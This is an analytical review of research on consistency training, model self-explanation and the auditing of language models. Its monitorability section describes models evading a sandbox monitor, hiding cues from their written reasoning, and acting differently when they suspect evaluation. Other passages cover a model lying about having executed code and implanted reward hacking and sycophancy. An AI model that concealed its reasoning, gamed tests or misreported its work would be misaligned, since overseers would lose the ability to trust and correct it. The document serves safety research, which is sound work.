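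## Whether consistency makes a model easier to read and audit

An auditor can examine only a small sample of the situations in which people will use a model. Consistency should make that sample more informative. If a model treats a pesticide as safe no matter who asks, an auditor can use one good reading of its view to predict how it will answer elsewhere. If it treats the pesticide as safe when a farmer asks and dangerous when a conservationist asks, each reading holds only for its own context, and there seems to be no single view to find.

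Auditors can read a model through a probe, an interview, or its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Pres and colleagues expect more consistent models to be more predictable and easier to audit. They also think a model that could reliably explain its own behaviour would be worth some loss of accuracy, because opacity keeps language models out of high-stakes work.

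But a stable view helps an auditor only if the auditor's tool measures that view rather than something correlated with it, and only if the view guides the model's behavior. The argument also overstates how hard inconsistent models are to audit. A model that agrees with whoever is asking gives the farmer and the conservationist opposite answers, but an auditor who discovers this simple rule can predict both.

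### Does a model believe the part it plays?

A model may represent the facts the same way in every context even if its claims change. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical personas: ten real people, such as Darwin, and five generic types from a period. For each persona, they wrote false statements that the person would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They scored the statements with a truth probe, scaled so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1.

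The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B its personas in several ways. The simplest were a description of the character in the prompt and a list of biographical facts. They also fine-tuned the model on 300 answers written in character. A more extensive method, *Open Character Training*, trains the model to prefer answers that fit a short written description of the character's outlook, and then to describe itself as that character. For comparison, they used *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes it misbehave much more widely.

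The researchers also adapted two of Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief. They measured how often the model defended a false claim when a user objected that many experts disagreed, and how often it reasoned from the claim when answering a related question.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
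| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows cover beliefs from the persona's own period. In the last row, the probe score is for falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or endorse their perpetrators, while the other two figures cover 13 kinds of claim.

The model fine-tuned on in-character answers identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but it rarely defended the character's mistakes and often retracted them while staying in character. Giving in to pressure doesn't fully explain this, because when a claim was both true and accepted in the period, the model defended it 65% of the time. Prompting also left the probe scores nearly unchanged. In light role-play, then, the model seems to keep its own view of the facts despite the character's claims, and a probe can detect that view where an interview with "Darwin"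 would miss it. A model can therefore have a single underlying view even if it contradicts itself across contexts.

This no longer holds after deeper training. After Open Character Training, the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. A probe trained on the original model detected the rise in the character's falsehoods but not the fall in modern truths, which appeared only when the researchers trained a new probe. An auditor who reuses an old probe after further training could miss similar changes.

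The behavioural and probe results also differ on how much the deeper methods changed the model. Open Character Training and emergent misalignment produced similar rates of defence, but emergent misalignment moved the probe score more than twice as far. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that behaviour and probes each mislead when used alone. On individual statements from the fine-tuned personas, the two measures do correlate, but weakly (0.21). The model defended about 7% of claims with a probe score one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

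The probe may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds. After fine-tuning, the falsehoods that the persona would have accepted scored 0.43, almost halfway to true, but only 0.05 of that came from training the model to play the persona.

### Training a description to match behaviour

Interviewing a model is useful only if it can describe itself accurately, and most models do this poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* asked models to predict their own behaviour under different conditions, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer in each of many academic subjects when a user pushed back. The correlation between prediction and behaviour averaged 0.04. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The predictions were repeatable, so noise in the answers does not explain the low correlations.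 Llama 3.3 70B's predictions were perfectly consistent but useless to an auditor, because it predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject.

Pres and colleagues propose training models directly for the missing agreement. Their *meta-level* consistency function scores how well a model's description of itself fits a set of its ordinary outputs. They work through several cases, three of which bear directly on auditing.

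The first concerns internal mechanisms. A model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". In *activation patching*, researchers copy activations from "Rome is the capital of" into one layer and check whether the answer changes to "Italy". They also ask the model which layer it uses to retrieve the location of Paris. The score is 0 if the model's explanation accounts for what the patching did, and −1 if it does not.

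Researchers can check written reasoning in a similar way, by changing the factor cited as decisive. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason. If the model still rejects the application when researchers raise the income, but accepts it when they change the applicant's name, low income was not the real reason.

For calibration, the model gives a probability q that it will answer a question correctly. Researchers then sample N answers, mark each aᵢ = 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and compare q with the average mark. If the score is minus the squared difference, a model that outputs 0.9 and gets six out of ten answers right receives −(0.9 − 0.6)² = −0.09. The model can get the best score only if q matches its actual success rate.

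Training can change either a model's description of its behaviour or the behaviour itself, as with *Self-CTRL*. Pres and colleagues expect each to help the other, since a model that behaves well should be easier to explain and one that explains itself should be easier to correct. They report no experiment on this, and the available evidence is discouraging. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models fine-tuned on records of their own behaviour got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the fine-tuning also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before.

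### Experiments on trained self-description

The patching case builds on *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which trained five models to describe features inside Llama 3.1 8B. The models could also describe features that were not in their training data. This ability relied on *privileged access*, which means that a model can explain its own internals better than it can explain a different model's.

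Finding correct explanations to train on is hard because nobody has a record of a model's true reasons. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used "pseudo-faithful" explanations instead. It measured which word in a text most influenced the model's classification, then trained the model to give that word in its explanation.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) avoided the problem by fine-tuning copies of a model to have known behaviours. It then trained one small add-on that made every copy describe its own behaviour. Other researchers had trained a separate model to exploit flaws in its reward system, and that model reported its biases eight times as often with the add-on as without it.

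A transcript in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) shows the problem these methods have to overcome. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, falsely claimed to have executed some code, then maintained the claim when the user asked about it directly. The two statements agree, so a consistency function that compared them would give the highest score to a false account. Exposing the falsehood requires checking it against a record of what happened, such as a command log. Pressure to be consistent may even make such a lie more likely to persist, since repeating it keeps the model's statements in agreement.

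The study therefore added a third role to the conversation, an *observer*, to answer the questions. The observer runs on the same weights as the assistant but refers to the assistant in the third person, and its training rewards only accuracy, not pleasing the user. In some training examples, the observer saw a prompt and had to predict what the assistant would do. In others, the researchers instructed the assistant to adopt some trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the resulting answer without seeing the instruction. In a later stage, the observer had to predict how the assistant's behaviour would change if the prompt were edited, and the researchers checked its probability against a sample of real responses. A separate training signal kept the assistant close to its original behaviour.

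The table shows how well each method detected misbehaviour on five tests the observer was not trained on, including tests for sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. As in the Ctrl-Z test, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but the assistant reports on itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
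| A different model reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| A decoder translates the activations into words | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant directly | 0.776 |

Two larger models trained on the same data but not sharing the assistant's weights scored only 0.684 and 0.647, so the observer probably uses information that isn't in the transcript. Its lead is less secure than the averages suggest. The cheating test had only 40 cases, and another method did slightly better on lying under pressure. The assistant also wrote no reasoning, which made the task harder for any method that only reads text. When the methods could reason before giving a verdict, the observer roughly matched the best transcript reader.

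Training the observer also made every other detection method work better on average on the retrained assistant, although nobody had trained the assistant to be easier to monitor. This supports the auditing argument, but the training rewarded agreement with actual behaviour. The result is not evidence that making a model's answers agree with one another would also make the model easier to monitor.

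### How imitation can hide an influence

BCT, which trains a model to repeat its clean answer despite a misleading cue, can make the model harder to monitor. Suppose a prompt includes a stranger's argument for option (B), and the model writes that the argument persuades it and chooses (B). Anyone reading the reasoning can see the influence. BCT trains the model to imitate a reply that doesn't mention the argument, because the model wrote that reply to a prompt without it. Training therefore makes the model less likely to mention such arguments, as well as less likely to be influenced by them. If an argument still influences the model on a new question, the model may not mention it, and someone reading the reasoning would have no warning of the influence.

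Imran and colleagues designed Rate Matching Consistency Training (RMCT) to separate the two effects. It uses reinforcement learning and looks only at outcomes. The researchers sample many responses to the prompt with the cue and many to the prompt without it. Let T be 1 if a response chooses the option that the cue favours and 0 if it doesn't, let p be the share of responses with the cue that choose it, and let p₀ be the share without the cue. Each response to the prompt with the cue receives the reward

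−(p − p₀)(T − p).

If the model picks the favoured option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without, a response that picks it receives −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other response receives −0.35 × (−0.40) = 0.14. Once the two rates are equal, every reward is zero. Nothing else in the response affects the reward, so a model that discusses the stranger's argument and rejects it gets the same reward as one that never mentions it.

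Their experiment compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, using one training cue and five new ones. The training cue was an argument for a wrong option, and the test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge. To measure concealment, the researchers looked at questions where adding the cue switched the model's answer to the option the cue favoured, and counted how often the response mentioned the cue.

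BCT substantially reduced these mentions in both models, for the cue used in training and on average across the other five cues. RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any of the other five. In gpt-oss-20b, it raised their average mention rate but reduced mentions of the training cue. Models fine-tuned the same way as in BCT, but only on clean prompts, kept mentioning cues at close to the original rate, so the drop under BCT comes from training for consistency rather than from fine-tuning itself.

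RMCT reduced the influence of the training cue less than BCT did. On new cues, it matched BCT for Llama and did better for gpt-oss-20b. It needed only 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but it sampled 128 responses to each of two versions of every question, or 16,384 in all.

Chance makes these results harder to interpret. Without a cue, the untrained models answered only 13% and 11% of questions correctly, so they must often have been guessing, and some answers will have switched to the favoured option by chance. In those cases, there was no influence to mention. If BCT removed most of the real influence, chance would account for a larger share of the remaining switches, and mentions would become rarer without any concealment. This probably isn't the main explanation. On gpt-oss-20b, mentions fell even though BCT did not reduce the average number of switches on new cues.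 On Llama, RMCT reduced switches as much as BCT did, yet mentions held up.

The practical loss to a monitor may be smaller than the measured loss, because the count included even oblique references that a reader unaware of the cue would miss. RMCT also does not guarantee open reasoning. Imran and colleagues note that rewarding outcomes can still change the reasoning behind them, and they tested only two fairly small models.

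### Monitoring the newest models

Even a model that never learned to hide a cue may not write out its real reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, studies *monitorability*. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

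Tests summarised in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

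In another test, the researchers told models to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

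OpenAI researchers expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that base models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

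Consistency cannot make up for this loss. A model might hold one stable view on every question and still act on reasoning that doesn't appear in its text. A probe or an observer might recover some of that reasoning, but *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tested its observer on a 27-billion-parameter model, which is much less advanced than the systems AISI is worried about.

Auditors have strong reason to want a model to behave consistently whether or not it suspects a test. If it doesn't, its test results are a poor guide to what it will do in ordinary use, however many tests the auditor runs. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

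Imran and colleagues list this problem among those that rate matching could address in future, by training a model to misbehave equally often in prompts that look like tests and prompts that don't. BCT would be a poor choice here because it would train the model to imitate replies that don't mention tests, and such mentions are among the few signs an auditor has that a model has noticed it is being tested.

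## When consistency training strengthens bad behaviour

Consistency training spreads a model's existing answers to more situations, so its value depends on how good those answers are. Irpan and colleagues acknowledged that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani, two researchers at AISI, tested this on models that already misbehaved. They hypothesised that consistency training can make some bad behaviours rarer and others more common.

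### 108 flawed models

They built 108 *model organisms*, models with a deliberately implanted flaw. Five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters each received four flaws, in five training runs per flaw. Two versions of Llama 3.1 70B received each flaw once. The flaws were:

- *Reward hacking*, or earning a high score without doing the task. The models learned tricks such as writing code that works only on the known test cases.
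- *Emergent misalignment*, here the broad misbehaviour that follows from training on risky financial advice. The test used open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.
- *Spurious correlation*. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" were always positive. The test used reviews that broke this pattern.
- *Sycophancy*. The models saw about 20 examples in which a user correctly stated the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirmed it. In the test, the user's answer was wrong.

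Before consistency training, the average rates of these flaws were 76%, 18%, 40% and 78% respectively.

Each flawed model then went through one of seven kinds of consistency training. Five are *label-generation* methods, which have the model write answers to new prompts and then fine-tune it on those answers. Self-Confidence samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability per token. Diverse-Decoding produces three answers by different sampling procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model ranks highest. Multi-View Consistency asks for an answer in three formats and keeps the answer in the ordinary format only if it agrees with at least one of the others. Self-Refinement has the model improve its own draft. Self-Rewarding has the model grade its answer from 0 to 5 and adds the grade to the training text. The other two are BCT and ACT,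 which train a model to treat a prompt that contains a cue the same way as the prompt without it.

### Which flaws grew and which shrank

The table shows the average change in each flaw's rate, in percentage points, for the models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
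| Self-Confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse-Decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-View Consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-Refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

Across all methods and model sizes, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. Spurious correlation fell in half of the runs, as it would by chance.

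These figures come from the paper's appendix. Some figures in the main text differ because they include two more runs on the 70-billion-parameter models, which reduces Diverse-Decoding's effect on reward hacking from 27.7 points to 21.5. The main text also reports 602 runs in total, but the tables add up to 682, apparently because BCT and ACT had 80 runs each and the text includes only 80 for the two together.

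Results varied widely from run to run. After correction for multiple comparisons, the direction of change was statistically significant in only six of the 28 combinations of method and flaw. Four were reductions in reward hacking and emergent misalignment under both BCT and ACT. The other two were increases in sycophancy under Self-Confidence and ACT. BCT's ten-point increase in sycophancy could be due to chance, since sycophancy fell in 7 of its 20 runs.

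The large effects of BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, models averaged 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT. A model that can no longer follow a task will rarely find a way to cheat at it. It may also fail to correct a user's arithmetic, which could count as agreement because the judge in the sycophancy test could choose only between "agreed" and "corrected". Damage could therefore reduce cheating while increasing measured sycophancy. However, the MMLU figures are doubtful because the same 482 label-generation runs average about 52% in one appendix table and about 33% in another.

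In tests of emergent misalignment, a judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. In a re-analysis of 75 runs, consistency training mostly removed responses that scored between 20 and 40, and had less effect on the worst ones.

### A side effect on harmful requests

The researchers also tested the models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests on which a higher score means more harmful compliance. After consistency training, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. One appendix passage describes a higher score as safer, but this contradicts the main text, and Han and colleagues also use high scores to mark successful attacks. Correctly read, the appendix shows that the implanted flaw became rarer while harmful compliance increased in 46.5% of runs.

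An average of 0.113 is still low. The starting score was close to zero, and some of the flawed models may have been bad at answering, in which case part of the increase would come from regaining that ability. Africa and Mani report no StrongREJECT scores for models trained on their own answers without a consistency method, so the increase may come from the extra fine-tuning. Either way, a developer who checked only the targeted flaw would have missed the increase.

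### Brittle and stable faults

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses *brittle* faults, which change or disappear when the prompt or sampling changes, and amplifies *stable* ones, which keep the same form.

A majority vote makes the idea concrete, although none of the seven methods uses one. Suppose a developer samples five answers to each prompt and trains the model on whichever kind of answer wins. If each answer has the fault with probability p, the faulty side wins with probability

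10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

A fault present in 60% of answers wins about 68% of votes, while one present in 30% wins about 16%. If training makes the model's answers match the votes, repeating the procedure raises the first fault's rate from 68% to 81% and then to 95%.

This assumes that the faulty answers all agree. Suppose the 60% is split evenly among three different tricks, while the honest 40% are all identical. If the most common exact answer wins, with ties broken at random, one of the tricks wins only about 49% of the time. Voting therefore makes a fault more common when the faulty answers agree and less common when they vary, even though the fault starts out equally common in both cases.

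The distinction matters because reward hacking and sycophancy were almost equally common at the start, so a vote between faulty and sound answers would have increased both. The researchers found that sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacks varied greatly. When they compared the training answers that the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Instruct versions of Llama gave to the same prompts, the answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

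This is weak evidence for the rule. It compares two models, whereas the rule is about how stable one model's behaviour is. The sycophancy prompts were also all about greatest common divisors, so the answers to them would probably have been more alike anyway. The rule can't predict anything unless researchers can measure stability before training.

With label-generation methods on the two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by an average of 22.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may cheat more systematically, which would make the same fault stable in a large model but brittle in a small one. They did not measure this, and they had only one run for each combination of model and method.

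Studies of actual majority voting show the same pattern as the illustration. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a method that rewards a model for matching the majority of its own answers. When jailbreak prompts were mixed into the maths questions used for training, models that had mostly refused them became more likely to refuse. A Qwen model that had complied with 78% of one set of these prompts became more likely to comply. The effect was much stronger for refusals than for compliance. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training on a popular wrong answer makes it more popular, so it wins later votes more easily. Wrong majorities were more common on harder questions.

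### How much does selection explain?

Two of the label-generation methods, Self-Confidence and Diverse-Decoding, choose the highest-scoring of several answers. Africa and Mani prove when this kind of selection increases a fault. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is faulty. If a method draws k independent answers and keeps the one with the highest score, then

P(the chosen answer is faulty) = E[η(highest of the k scores)].

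The highest of k scores tends to be higher than a single score. Selection therefore makes faults more common if the fault rate η rises with the score, and rarer if η falls. When η rises, a larger k makes faults more common still.

Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 50% of the high-scoring answers are faulty, compared with 30% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is faulty 40% of the time. If we sample three answers and choose the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one scores high is 7/8, so the chosen answer is faulty with probability 7/8 × 50% + 1/8 × 30% = 47.5%. If both groups had a fault rate of 40%, choosing by score would not change the fault rate.

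The measured curves were close to this last case. When the researchers sorted answers by score, the fault rate usually varied by less than 10 points between the best- and worst-scoring groups. For Diverse-Decoding and reward hacking on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the rate stayed between 47% and 56%. The chosen answers' fault rate is an average of η, so selection can't move it outside η's range, and selection alone can't explain changes of 20 points or more.

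Varying the number of candidates led to the same conclusion. Self-Rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22.0% with one candidate and by 7.3% with sixteen. Self-Confidence did slightly better with four candidates than with one, while Diverse-Decoding increased reward hacking with two or four. It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. The reduction reported in a companion experiment, 39.0% from a baseline of 22.78%, cannot be in percentage points.

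### Training on the model's own answers

The most informative control, *greedy self-training*, removes scoring and selection. The model writes one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, and then trains on these answers. Across 20 runs per flaw, reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Both shares are similar to those for the label-generation methods.

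The changes differ more in size. Greedy self-training reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points on average, more than Self-Confidence, Multi-View Consistency or Self-Rewarding but far less than Diverse-Decoding or BCT. It reduced emergent misalignment by only 0.8 points, compared with 5.3 for Self-Refinement and over 17 for BCT and ACT. Self-training can explain the direction of many of the improvements, but not the size of the largest ones.

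Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is probably *distribution shift*, a difference between the answers a method produces for training and those the model would normally give. They define it as the average of

KL(Q(· | x) ‖ P(· | x)),

where P is the flawed model's distribution of answers to prompt x, Q is the distribution of training answers, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. If Q equals P, the model is training on fair samples of its own output and has nothing to learn on average. But always taking the likeliest token, or asking for an improved draft, produces a different mix of answers. Training moves the model toward that mix even if nobody chooses between candidates.

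The researchers also replaced some of the training answers with another model's. When half came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, reward hacking fell more than it had with no answers replaced. When half came from the stronger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the improvement almost disappeared. The source of the answers seems to matter more than their quality. However, with no answers replaced, the two versions of this experiment should have had the same conditions, yet reward hacking fell by 19.5% in one and 24.9% in the other. Differences smaller than that gap could be noise.

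This case for distribution shift rests mainly on ruling out other explanations. The paper does not report whether runs with a larger shift also had larger changes in behaviour, and the researchers describe the causal account as incomplete.

Sycophancy needs a further explanation, because greedy self-training left its average rate almost unchanged (−0.7 points) while four of the five label-generation methods increased it. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to scoring and selection, but this is hard to reconcile with the flat curves they found, including for sycophancy. Two of the methods with the largest increases, Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding, also do not choose among candidates in the main experiments. Asking a model to revise or grade its answer may encourage validation and praise. In matched comparisons, only Multi-View Consistency increased sycophancy significantly more than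 the control, and most of the methods also sampled more randomly than the control.

Sycophancy also increased on average when an outside reward model, instead of the model itself, chose the training answers. It fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points. This method resembles *rejection sampling*, a common step in training commercial models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) likewise shows theoretically that choosing the best of many answers amplifies any behaviour that is over-represented among those with the highest rewards.

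### Why Irpan and colleagues found the opposite

BCT and ACT made Irpan and colleagues' models less sycophantic on average, but made Africa and Mani's models more sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models answered clean prompts before training. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose clean answers are usually good, so training spread good behaviour. Africa and Mani's model organisms were already systematically sycophantic, so their clean answers were often sycophantic too, and training spread the sycophancy.

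Other experiments support this explanation. Imran and colleagues applied BCT to two of the same models without an implanted flaw, and both became less susceptible to the cue used in training. The choice of model therefore doesn't account for the difference.

Gautam and colleagues ran a closer test by applying BCT to three models with an implanted flaw. They first trained the models on harmful material under a system prompt that announced the bad behaviour, for instance that the model writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful. Models trained this way behave well without the prompt but can misbehave when someone restores it. BCT then trained them to answer with the prompt as they did without it. Misbehaviour under the restored prompt fell to nearly zero, and paraphrases of the prompt also lost most of their effect. So an implanted flaw does not by itself make consistency training backfire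 if the answers the model learns to copy are sound.

The explanation fits Africa and Mani's own BCT and ACT runs less well. Their example of a clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without suggesting an answer, so the model has no opinion to agree with. The clean answers might still have contained misplaced praise or wrong arithmetic, but the paper does not report how often they did. Damage to the models is another possible explanation.

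### Base and instruction-tuned models

The increase in sycophancy under label-generation methods also depended on the model's earlier training. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but barely changed (−0.2) in the Instruct version, which had been further trained as an assistant. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both.

Africa and Mani credit reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, with protecting the Instruct version. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the paper doesn't report their starting rates separately. If the Instruct version was already close to 100% sycophantic after the flaw was implanted, its rate had little room to increase.

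RLHF does not reliably prevent sycophancy either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that it can make models more sycophantic when agreeing with false claims is rewarded more than correcting them. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), real preference data create this incentive only in some cases. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Whether RLHF protects against sycophancy probably depends on the data a developer uses.

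### Limits and recommendations

All four flaws were artificial, and faults that arise in ordinary training may be more or less stable. Language models judged many of the responses, so their errors affect the results. The study also did not test *scheming*, in which a model hides its aims and pretends to cooperate. Africa and Mani expect scheming to be coherent and goal-directed, so under their rule consistency training would strengthen it. The rule has limited support, but the possible harm makes this prediction worth testing.

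They recommend removing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, for example through supervised training or RLHF. Developers should not assume that choosing among more candidates makes a model safer. They should also check for misbehaviour after consistency training as well as before, at the scale they intend to deploy, even if the model has already had RLHF.

The first recommendation helps only with faults that developers know about. They can at least inspect a sample of the answers they are about to train on, since the contrast with Irpan and colleagues suggests that faults in those answers will spread. The advice to test again after training is better supported, because it doesn't depend on the brittle-versus-stable rule or on any theory of the cause. Those tests need to cover more than the fault the training was meant to fix.

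## Whether more consistent beliefs make a system more capable

If consistency training spreads good answers, a model should behave better, but it may also become more capable. Greater consistency could draw out abilities the model rarely uses, add new ones, or make existing ones more reliable over long tasks.

Repeated attempts help to show whether training added a new ability or drew out one the model already had. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 10% of attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. Training that raises its success rate on a single attempt to 60% makes the model much more useful, but it could already solve the problem. If training had added a new ability, the trained model would solve problems that the original almost never solves, however often it tries. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that much ordinary fine-tuning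 only draws out existing ability. Given enough attempts at each problem, base models do as well as their fine-tuned versions, and sometimes better.

Reliability needs a different test, because small differences in accuracy per step compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a task of 100 independent steps about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time. Researchers could look for this effect by giving a model tasks of increasing length before and after consistency training, but the evidence so far comes from short questions. The effect may be smaller than the arithmetic suggests, because agents can fix some mistakes and a very consistent model may repeat the same mistake whenever it tries again.

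### An assistant trained without human labels

The best evidence for drawing out comes from ICM, which searches for labels that a model finds predictable from one another. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested it at commercial scale, using data from the training of Anthropic's public Claude models. They used ICM to label which of two responses was better, then used the labels to train a *reward model*, which scores answers, from Claude 3 Haiku. Using reinforcement learning with those scores, they turned the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku into an assistant. For comparison, they trained a second assistant in a similar way with human labels.

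The ICM reward model was more accurate than the human-supervised one on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. A preference model based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rated the ICM-trained assistant above the human-supervised one.

The results were more mixed with a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses and trained each assistant on 250,000 episodes of maths, coding and instruction following. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the two assistants' answers about the same on average. The ICM-trained assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat.

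Both experiments compare two sources of labels, not the same model before and after it becomes more consistent. They show that a base model's own labels for which answers are good can train an assistant about as well as professional human labels can. Since ICM's labels contain no outside information about which answers are right, the natural explanation is that the method draws out abilities the base model already has. That would also explain why the base model's size matters. On TruthfulQA, ICM fell somewhat short of the true labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but roughly matched them with the 70-billion-parameter version. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* lists debate and bootstrapping among other label-free methods that have matched training on true labels.

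Drawing out abilities a model already has can increase risk, even though it adds no new ones. A model that does something dangerous on request poses more risk than one that can do it once in a thousand attempts. ICM is also most useful where human labels are poor, so it could bring out abilities that ordinary training leaves unused.

### Learning from the most common answer

ICM asks whether labels fit together across many questions. A simpler approach looks for agreement among a model's answers to one question. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, turned this into a training method, ScPO, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025:

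1. Sample several solutions to a problem, typically eight, and count the final answers.
2. Skip the problem if the most common answer gets too few votes. For the maths tasks, the first round required at least half.
3. Train the model to prefer a solution that reaches the most common answer to one that reaches the rarest.
4. Repeat with the newly trained model, adding problems that a language model has written.

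Each pair of solutions has a weight proportional to the gap in votes between their answers. If five solutions give 12, two give 10 and one gives 15, the preference for 12 over 15 has a weight of (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (MATH). "Vote" means taking the most common answer from eight sampled solutions. The last row shows the results of a similar method that used the true answers.

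| Training | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, vote | MATH, one answer | MATH, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 51.8% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| ScPO, one round | 61.0% | 71.5% | 17.4% | 25.7% |
| ScPO, two rounds | 63.9% | 71.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |
| True answers, two rounds | 64.3% | 72.6% | 20.3% | 26.9% |

After one round of training on GSM8K, a single answer from the trained model was more accurate than a majority vote among eight answers from the original, so the model had done more than learn to reproduce its old majority answers. The extra accuracy could come from new ability or from learning how to lay out a solution. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a few randomly labelled examples in a prompt, which teach little except the form of the task, could close more than half of a similar gap.

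In the second round, single answers improved again, but the accuracy of the vote fell slightly on both datasets. The model was giving its usual answer more often, without getting better at finding the right one. This made it more reliable only when asked once, and reduced the benefit of asking several times. On GSM8K, voting added 10.5 points after the first round and 7.2 after the second.

On ZebraLogic, a harder test made up of 1,000 logic grid puzzles, two rounds of training raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 11.6% to 18.1%, just above the 17.2% of the 70-billion-parameter version. Most of the gain came from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard puzzles it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%. The benchmark has no separate training set, so Prasad and colleagues trained on the test puzzles, without the solutions. The few newly solved hard puzzles are therefore weak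 evidence of new ability.

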